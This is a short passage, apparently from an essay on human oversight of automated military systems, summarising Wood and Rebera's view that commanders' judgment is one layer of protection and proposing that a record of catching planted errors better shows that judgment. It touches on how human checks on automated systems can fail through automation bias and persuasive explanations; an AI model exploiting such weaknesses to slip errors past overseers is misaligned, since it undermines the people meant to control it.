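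Wood and Rebera concede that few users will be experts in both their own field and the technology, and that automation bias may distort a commander's view of how tightly to restrict a system, the decision her judgment is supposed to get right. They present judgment as one layer of protection alongside technical and institutional ones. Superiors can decide for commanders who lack good judgment only if they can identify those commanders. A commander's record of catching planted errors, including errors with convincing explanations, would be better evidence of her judgment than her rank or confidence.
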